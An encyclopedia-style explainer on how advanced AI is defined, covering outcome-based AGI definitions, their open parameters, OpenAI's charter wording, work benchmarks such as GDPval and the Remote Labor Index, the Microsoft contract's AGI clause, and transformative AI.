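# Functional endpoints, levels and milestones in definitions of advanced AI

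## What functional endpoints, levels and milestones are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a label for roughly human-level AI across many tasks, but it has no agreed definition. Companies name it as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and people occasionally claim that it already has, so they all need some account of what would count. Some accounts start from what intelligence is. Others define AGI only by what a system can do, or by what changes in the world once it exists.

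A functional endpoint is a definition that states what a system will be able to do or bring about, without explaining what intelligence is or how the system works. For example, METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that tests AI models, uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including projects that take several months. OpenAI's charter contains another example in its phrase "most economically valuable work". "Functional" here does not refer to functionalism in the philosophy of mind, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, because a functional endpoint makes no claim about mental states.

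A level scheme uses ordered grades instead of a single threshold, so every present or future system fits into one of them. For instance, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a general system "Competent" once it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

Forecasters also use milestones, which are specific, datable achievements that mark progress, alone or in a series. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest watching for when AI systems can complete multiweek software engineering projects by themselves. When that happens, they want planners who assumed AGI was far off to reconsider, though they do not equate the milestone with AGI.

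Concept definitions, by contrast, start from an account of what intelligence is. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses tasks that test separate cognitive abilities, with well-educated people as the standard, and warns that its measurements do not directly predict automation. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in picking up new skills. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines it as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A program that did a whole office's work could still fall short of Chollet's definition if its makers had trained it on every task beforehand. A program that learned very quickly but had not yet been taught a trade could meet Chollet's definition, but it would fall short of METR's.

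Some definitions do not fit a single category. Mark Gubrud, who coined the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, required a system to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The first requirement would suit a concept definition, while the second is a functional endpoint.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the kind of definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under level schemes, psychological definitions or definitions based on learning efficiency. Under definitions based on economic effect,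 it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise shows only that verdicts can diverge.

### Why people turned to outcomes

The preference for outcomes is much older than the term AGI. Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and that if the definitions came from common usage, an opinion poll would settle the matter, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typewritten questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

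This turns a question about thinking into a question about error rates, which can be answered without defining thinking. Typewritten messages also keep the machine's body from affecting the result. Later in the paper Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", though he conceded that opinions would differ on whether his substitute was a fair one. He also considered the objection that a machine might give the right answers and feel nothing, and replied that by so strict a standard nobody could know that other people think either. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the same argument from writers who point out that people infer general intelligence in one another from behaviour alone, and who want machines to be judged the same way.

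Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and that such a machine could lose the imitation game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Failing the game is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think, even though success would count in its favor.

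Turing also left the pass mark unclear. His first standard was whether the machine fools the interrogator as often as the man does. The better-known figure comes from his forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. If the man fools the interrogator in 40 games out of 100 and the machine does so in 32, the machine fulfils the forecast but falls short of the first standard. Part of the current disagreement is also about what counts as passing. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds some people who believe that language models have passed the test and so show signs of intelligence, others who accept that the models passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others who deny that they passed. Morris and colleagues think that modern models pass some versions of the test,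 but conclude that it cannot serve as a criterion for AGI because in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled.

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with a more demanding "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a 2005 article for *AI Magazine*. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his requirement that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", with progress measured by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". He drew his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. They include paralegals, computer programmers and marriage counsellors, but also dishwashers and roofers' helpers, so the test covers physical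 work, which Turing had excluded. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what else they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

The employment test is closer than a parlour game to what most people want to know about AI, but its wording is loose. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reproduces the article's abstract, which refers to "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", a lower bar than all jobs. In the passage, Nilsson doesn't specify who judges whether a job is done "acceptably". A thousand separate programs that each did one job would also pass, although Nilsson himself argued for general-purpose systems that could be taught any job.

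Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal because they thought human general intelligence was so varied that a complete and fine-grained measure of it was practically impossible, and that a high-level goal was the best researchers could agree on at that stage. Morris and colleagues give two further reasons for judging machines by their capabilities. Capabilities are far easier to measure than whether a machine thinks, and they matter more for its effects on the world. They contrast this approach with "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and note that scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine has attributes such as consciousness. More recently, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* returns to work as the standard. Its "Turing-AGI Test" requires a system to do work tasks as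 well as a person one might hire. The proposal is partly a response to businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters, which usually set themselves a much lower bar.

### The eight open parameters

A definition based on an outcome usually leaves some choices open. Someone must settle these choices, called open parameters, before anyone can say whether a system meets the definition. Aguilera Briones finds three in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, has a longer list that includes running costs. Eight open parameters matter for the definitions in common use.

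The everyday sentence "AI can do an accountant's job" is enough to show them. Suppose a firm has tried out a system, with the following invented results. An accountant there works 40 hours a week. Bookkeeping, draft tax returns and monthly reconciliations (checking the books against the bank's records) take 24 of those hours. Client meetings and judgements on doubtful items take the other 16 and bring in two-thirds of the fees. The system does the 24 hours' work and none of the rest. It gets 97% of reconciliations right, while the firm's accountants get 99% and an untrained adult would get far fewer. When papers are missing, it stops until a person finds them. It finishes overnight but costs twice what an accountant is paid for the same work. The firm has run it only on last year's files, and the company that sells it marked the results.

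| Open parameter | Generous reading: yes | Strict reading: no |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and their weights | Weighted by hours: 60 per cent of the job | Weighted by fees: a third of the job |
| Share that counts as "most" | More than half | At least nine-tenths |
| Comparison class | An untrained adult | The firm's accountants |
| Reliability | 95 reconciliations in 100 right | A year without errors for 80 clients in 100 |
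| Human help | A person may supply missing papers | None |
| Cost and speed | Any cost, by the next morning | No dearer than an accountant |
| Feasibility or deployment | It can do the work on old files | Firms use it for live clients |
| Who tests and declares | The seller | An independent examiner |

Both readings are reasonable and rest on the same facts. If all the generous choices are accepted except one, which is replaced by its strict version, the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The exception is the last row, where it changes to "nobody knows yet".

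Tasks can be weighted by hours to study how people spend their time, or by fees to study income. Before any weighting, someone has to decide which tasks to count. Nilsson counted dishwashing, while Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks. They also point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value.

The share is a separate choice, because "most" could mean 51 per cent or 95. AI Impacts makes a good case against choosing "all", even though it seems more precise. If a few diners insist on human waiters, machines can never take over the whole of a waiter's job, even though those diners' preference has hardly any important consequences.

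The comparison class is the group of people a system is compared with. An untrained adult is a very low bar for accounting, and Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge written English against people who are literate and fluent in it. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first human-level system would already be superhuman, because, as AI Impacts notes, it would be far better than a person at many of them.

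Reliability depends heavily on the unit over which it is measured. If 97 months in 100 are correct and errors fall independently, the chance of a faultless year is 0.97^12, or about 69 per cent. The firm's accountants, at 99 months in 100, have about an 89 per cent chance, so a gap of two percentage points over a month becomes one of twenty over a year. Quality raises a related difficulty, which AI Impacts illustrates with machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. A definition of human-level AI that excludes these machines would allow AI to replace everybody without ever reaching human level, while one that includes them has to specify how much worse the work can be.

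A definition without the word "unaided" permits any amount of human help, from fetching a missing invoice to redoing the work. The reliability a system needs also depends on that help, since a success rate of 97 in 100 may be ample when someone checks the output but useless otherwise. On cost, AI Impacts asks whether a system that reproduces a person for ten billion dollars a year is human-level. Such a system would matter a good deal to anyone worried about what it might do, but it would not affect the labour market, where a machine has to be as cheap as the worker.

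Feasibility is whether a system could do the work, and deployment is whether people use it to do the work. Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to rest on feasibility, because law, ethics and social custom can keep a capable system out of use. Surveys of AI researchers have likewise included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues add a further stage, the transformation of society, and attribute much of the apparent disagreement about dates to forecasters having different stages in mind, though considerable disagreement remains even among people who share a definition. Feasibility is harder to verify, because outsiders can see deployment in payrolls and prices, while a claim of feasibility is only as reliable as the trial behind it. Deployment also doesn't always depend on feasibility. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observes that a new technology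 often transforms a whole process instead of simply doing what people did before. Software could therefore eliminate an accounts department without being able to do an accountant's job.

It also matters who runs the trial and announces the result. Aguilera Briones writes that an author's profiting from a particular verdict does not make a criterion false, but does make it less fit as a public standard, as with a safety rule that a firm has written for itself. An outside examiner does not solve every problem, because the test itself may be designed for people. The obvious test for an accounting system is the professional examination, but Davis warns that such tests exist to tell people apart, so they take for granted the abilities that people share. A pass therefore does not show that a machine would notice when a client has sent the wrong year's invoices, as an examiner could assume of a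 person.

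## OpenAI's definition of AGI as most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start helping it. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Anyone applying that rule has to decide what counts as AGI and estimate the chance of building it in that time, so any vagueness in the definition makes it less clear when the promise applies.

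### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" rules out tools such as spreadsheets, which add faster and more accurately than any clerk but need a person to decide which numbers to add and what to do with the total. The word "highly" allows some supervision without setting a limit. A system that works for a week from a one-page brief and comes back with two questions would presumably qualify, while one that does every step well but waits for a person to choose the next step presumably would not. Many real working arrangements fall between the two.

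The plural "systems" could mean versions of one general system or a large collection of specialised programs. If a collection is enough, the definition doesn't require any single system to be general, even though the term it defines includes the word "general". Nilsson's employment test didn't require this either.

"Outperform" requires more than "match". A system that did everything as well as a professional would meet the expert standard in METR's definition, but it would not outperform anyone unless speed or cost counted. Both probably should count, since employers care about them, but then somebody has to decide how much loss of quality a lower price can make up for, as with the cheap machine haircuts. The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term that surveys of AI researchers use, avoids part of this difficulty because it mentions cost.

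The definition does not specify which humans a system must outperform. Since it concerns economically valuable work, the comparison is most naturally with the people who already do each job. It is less clear what tools they may use. An engineer in 2026 works with AI models that did not exist when OpenAI wrote the charter. If the comparison allows these tools, an autonomous system has to outperform an engineer assisted by a system much like itself, and the standard rises with each new model. Excluding them would mean comparing the system with a way of working that engineers may have abandoned.

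Read plainly, "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as nursing, driving and roofing, so the definition is much harder to meet for software that has no robots to direct. METR's definition excludes physical work. It is less clear whether unpaid work counts, because cooking dinner adds to national income when a restaurant does it but not when a parent does.

The work that people do also changes over time. If machines take over half of today's work, people will move into work that machines still do badly, and new jobs will appear. AI systems could therefore fall short of "most" indefinitely if they are measured against the economy at the time, even after they can do everything that people were paid for in 2018. A fixed list of work from a particular year would prevent this, but the charter has no such list. The charter also doesn't require that anyone employ the systems, so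 a model that never left the laboratory could qualify if it was good enough.

### "Most" in an economy with three occupations

Whether a system meets OpenAI's definition can depend heavily on how "most" is counted, as a hypothetical economy illustrates. It has 100 workers in three occupations, and each worker divides their time equally among the tasks in their job. A new system outperforms them at some of those tasks.

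| Occupation | Workers | Yearly pay each | Tasks in the job | Tasks the system does better | Wage bill | Wages paid for those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40 | $30,000 | 60 | 54 | $1.2 million | $1.08 million |
| Nurses | 40 | $50,000 | 25 | 5 | $2.0 million | $0.40 million |
| Engineers | 20 | $120,000 | 15 | 3 | $2.4 million | $0.48 million |
| Total | 100 | | 100 | 62 | $5.6 million | $1.96 million |

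The system does better at 62 of the 100 tasks. Those tasks account for 48 per cent of all working hours but only 35 per cent of the wage bill, because the system is strongest in the job that pays least.

Counting tasks is the least reliable of these methods, because the number of tasks depends on how finely someone divides a job. Suppose a personnel officer merges the clerks' 60 tasks into 20 broader ones, and the system still outperforms the clerks at nine-tenths of them. The economy now has 60 tasks, and the system outperforms people at 26 of them, or 43 per cent, so it has lost its majority even though neither the system nor the clerks' work has changed.

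The wage bill fits the words "economically valuable" better, but it also changes. Suppose employers start using the system and this halves the clerks' pay. The tasks at which the system does better now account for $1.42 million out of $5 million, or 28 per cent, so the system's success has moved it further from the threshold. Using wages from the year before the system arrived would be a reasonable way to solve this problem, but OpenAI did not specify this in the charter.

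### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

No benchmark covers the whole economy. Two recent ones test AI systems on paid work, and the results they give are very different.

OpenAI researchers built the GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which is named after gross domestic product (GDP). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks cover the majority of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations, and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The researchers publicly released 220 tasks, an average of five for each occupation. Professionals grade the results by comparing a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. A public automated grader is more convenient, but someone has to check its grades.

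In the first results, from 2025, the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, and performance had been improving roughly linearly over time. Models did better with more context, more reasoning effort, or better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a series of steps. Patwardhan and colleagues also looked at whether models with human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than unaided experts. That comparison is useful to employers, but it doesn't test whether models are "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's definition requires.

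*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, the RLI, that tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, they obtained 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, or $600 on average. The projects include architecture, computer-aided design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the system's work on each project with what a paid professional produced. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the system's work to be at least as good.

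Hills's *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks* lists the rates for the six systems in the first round. The newer rates come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column below shows each rate as a number of projects out of 240.

| Results | System | Automation rate | Equivalent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
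| October 2025 | Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| Best before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

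Only four projects separated the best system from the worst in the first round, so their order means very little. The later rise is much too large to dismiss for the same reason, but its exact size is uncertain. If the 240 projects were a random sample of freelance work, 38 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 12 to 21 per cent. The Center for AI Safety also gave the three newest models stronger scaffolding, so the models may not account for the whole improvement.

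Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder both report a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent. The lower figure of 15.8 per cent is probably right unless the evaluators left some projects out, because it matches 38 of the 240 projects, while no whole number of projects out of 240 gives 16.1 per cent.

In October 2025, the best models were close to experts on one benchmark and failed at least 97 projects in 100 on the other. The two results are compatible, and the size of the unit being graded explains part of the gap. Suppose a freelance project has ten parts, and a system does each part acceptably 70 per cent of the time. If its failures are independent, it will deliver an acceptable project only 2.8 per cent of the time (0.7^10). The same system would score 70 per cent on a benchmark that graded the parts separately. If it improved to 83 per cent on each part, its success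 rate on whole projects would rise to about 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real failures are rarely independent, but the example shows how a moderate improvement on short tasks can look like a sudden jump on long ones.

The pass mark has a similar effect on a third benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 public tasks from long professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 73.1 per cent but has a pass rate of 42.6 per cent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4 per cent and has a pass rate of 45.9 per cent. Each model's two figures are for the same tasks, so the gap of roughly 30 points comes from the scoring method.

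GDPval and the RLI also cover different kinds of work. GDPval draws on occupations in large sectors, while the RLI includes a lot of design, animation and audio, where a client can immediately see or hear a small fault. A model that writes excellent reports may be poor at producing a usable 3D file. GDPval tasks are also well specified, so a person has already decided what needs doing.

Neither benchmark comes close to showing whether AI outperforms people at "most" work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both for the research group Epoch AI, along with a similar benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over an entire digital profession. The RLI's automation rate also gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight,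 so it would not show whether a system was completing most of the work by value, which was also the problem in the example of the economy with three occupations.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft put this definition in a contract, where vagueness can do more harm than in a mission statement. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become its preferred partner for commercialising its technology (Fortune, 2019). In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's original announcement, in which the company planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's rights would stop at AGI, so the two companies needed some way of telling when they had reached it.

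The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "system". Read literally, the singular excludes a collection of narrow programs, but the definition still doesn't clarify "most", "humans" or "outperforms".

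The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, then six people, would determine when the company had "attained AGI", according to OpenAI's own account, quoted by VentureBeat. An AGI system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The quoted terms contain no test for the board to apply and no procedure for Microsoft to challenge the board's decision.

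OpenAI's board, which alone could decide when AGI had arrived under a contract worth billions, also had reasons both to declare it and to hold off. Declaring AGI would free OpenAI's most valuable technology from Microsoft's licence, but it could damage relations with a company that OpenAI relied on for money and computing power. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, and can thereby move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

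#### The 100-billion-dollar threshold

In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported a further condition, based on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, an undisclosed 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this threshold as an addition to the phrase about outperforming humans, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. The evidence is weaker than for the 2019 wording because it comes from press reports about documents rather than a published agreement.

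The reported condition concerns the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI might have met it before earning them. Checking it would have required a forecast of future sales, prices and costs, and the published reports do not show who would have made the forecast or how many years it would have covered. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the companies had required profits already earned, the condition would have been easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but OpenAI would probably have needed many years to meet it.

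Profit is also a poor guide to what a system can do. An ordinary chatbot might earn its maker $100 billion from advertising without outperforming people at most work. A system that did outperform them might earn almost nothing if competitors offered equally good systems and drove the price down. The figure matters to investors because it determines whether they get the full return they bargained for, but it makes sense as a definition of AGI only within that agreement.

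#### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025 that supported OpenAI's reorganisation as a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft would hold roughly 27 per cent. Microsoft (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by its own decision. OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, because the announcement did not provide for the panel to look for AGI on its own initiative.

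The agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but would spread the payments over a longer period.

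The revenue share meant that OpenAI would gain from an early verdict, at Microsoft's expense. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the share was roughly 20 per cent, so OpenAI would owe Microsoft about $200 million for every further billion dollars of revenue before verification. This conflict of interest is a good reason to use an outside panel, but the panel's independence would depend on who chose its members and what standard they applied. The Decoder complained that the companies had published no definition or criteria and had not indicated who would sit on the panel.

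In another joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its new funding and partners did not change the October terms, and the companies added, in a passage Willison quotes, that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". So a contractual definition still existed, but the quoted passage does not give it. Outsiders could not tell whether the panel would use the charter's phrase, the profit threshold, both or something else.

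The heads of both companies were playing down the term even while it had this role in the contract. The Decoder notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had objected months earlier to companies declaring their own AGI milestones. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to talk about an automated AI researcher, which they hoped to have by March 2028.

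#### The end of the trigger

The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. The announcement does not contain the word AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

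OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said much the same. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a reporter asked him whether the company was formally declaring AGI, and he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He instead called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The full April contract is not public, so Brockman's answer and the announcement are the best available evidence that the clause has ended.

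The April terms work because they depend on the end of 2030 and a cap on payments, which anyone can check, rather than on the definition of AGI. Neither company can gain by arguing about what counts as human performance. In October 2025, the companies had already abandoned the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI outside Microsoft's commercial licence when they extended Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models. The April terms dealt with what still depended on whether AGI had been reached, chiefly how long the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive position would last.

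Musk's lawsuit could have led to a legal interpretation of the phrase, but the jurors did not have to decide when a machine outperforms humans at most work. Musk accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust by violating its mission, which is about AGI, and the jurors had to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told them that this was not "a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The Information reported before closing arguments that the concept of AGI had been present throughout the trial but had not been discussed directly.

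OpenAI's promise to assist a rival never depended on the contract. In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with the present than the charter was. OpenAI expects in them that there will be periods when it needs to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment to cooperate is broader than the charter's but less specific, because the quoted passage doesn't set odds or a period of years.

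### Economic value as a measure of intelligence

The charter's definition leaves parameters open, but its more basic problem is that economic value is not a cognitive property. The value of work depends on how much people want it, how many others can do it, and what the law allows. When the clerks' pay fell by half in the invented economy, the system's share of valuable work also fell, though the system was no less intelligent. Caring for a confused relative may take more understanding than filling in a tax return, yet it has no price when a family member does it.

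The objection is clearer in a farming country, where most of the valuable work is ploughing, sowing and harvesting. A fleet of self-driving farm machines could outperform people at most economically valuable work there. The machines would be highly autonomous, but hardly anyone would call them generally intelligent. In a country where people mostly work in offices, the same machines would fall far short of the definition. OpenAI presumably had a modern economy in mind, where the variety of jobs makes it difficult to succeed without broad abilities. In that case, economic value is indirect evidence of general intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on the economy.

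OpenAI has also used a wording that does not have this problem. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is about the systems and not the market. But this wording requires an account of what being smart is, a psychological question that the charter's definition avoids by relying on an economic measure instead.

The reply to the objection is that most people care mainly about effects on work. A government planning unemployment insurance needs to know whether machines will be able to do paid jobs, which it could not learn from a score for reasoning or memory. Prices also roughly reflect what people want done, so weighting tasks by price keeps a system from qualifying through skills that nobody has a use for. The farm machines do not undermine the definition for these purposes, because if they could replace most of a country's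 workers, its government would have an urgent problem whether or not anyone called them intelligent.

This is a good defence of the definition as a planning tool, but it doesn't show that a system which meets the definition is intelligent in any further sense. It also doesn't fit the charter's wording perfectly. OpenAI defined AGI by what systems can do better than people, while effects on work also depend on whether employers adopt those systems. If the definition is read as one about economic effect, a benchmark result could never be enough to meet it, and the evidence of replaced labour that Aguilera Briones asks for would be needed. A benchmark result could be enough on the more literal reading, but a government worried about unemployment would still have to find out whether anyone was losing work.

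## Transformative AI, defined by its effect on the world

Some definitions of advanced AI specify only its effect on the world, not what it can do. The best-known is by Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls AI "transformative" if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky was choosing causes to fund, and Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply, so he could set aside whether an AI system might have humanlike consciousness or emotions.

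Karnofsky admitted that this wording left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI satisfies it by any of three routes:

- **Science.** The AI could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- **Jobs.** It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
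- **AI-centred technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

The jobs route resembles the definition OpenAI published two years later, but it specifies that "most" means more than half, uses the 2016 economy as its baseline, and sets a limit on cost, all of which OpenAI left open. If AI pushed down clerks' pay, their work would still count at its 2016 value.

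Some routes depend on what a system can do, and others on its effects. A system could qualify through jobs without anyone employing it, whereas a weapon qualifies only once the transition is under way. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. For example, a system that could do half the world's jobs but was banned by every government would meet the detailed definition but not the short one. He used the detailed definition, which includes capabilities, to forecast a 10 per cent or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

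### Degrees of transformation

Readers often underestimated how large a change Karnofsky meant. Open Philanthropy later published a note to correct this, with charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller.

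Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it was still unclear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve, and proposed three levels of transformative AI. All of them require "practically irreversible change", meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity is an example, because getting rid of it would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

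| Level | Potential change | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible, in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Larger language models |
| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

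This scheme ranks effects by level, and its labels can easily mislead. Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to "radically transformative" in this scheme, where plain "transformative" means something closer to the effect of electricity. METR, for instance, cites an earlier version of the paper when it describes transformative AI as change comparable to the industrial revolution. Two forecasters who both expect transformative AI by 2035 may therefore be predicting very different things.

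Each level depends on a technology's potential, because nobody can be certain in advance what effects a system will have. A system can therefore be classified before its effects appear, but the classification is a forecast. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that surveillance, which they place in the lowest level, could have much wider effects than that level suggests if it made authoritarian rule very hard to overthrow.

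### Definitions stated as growth rates

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the comparison with the industrial revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast episode about her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She reasoned that world output grew by about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and about 1 per cent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration, from today's 2 to 3 per cent, would mean growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year.

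Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. This separates the arrival of transformative AI from its adoption, since software could qualify years before growth picked up. But nobody can observe the growth rate under full adoption until full adoption happens. Cotra needed something she could measure, and Epoch AI explains that her framework treats computing power as the key bottleneck in AI progress and uses it as a proxy. The accuracy of her forecast therefore depends on her assumptions about what a system trained with a given amount of computation could do.

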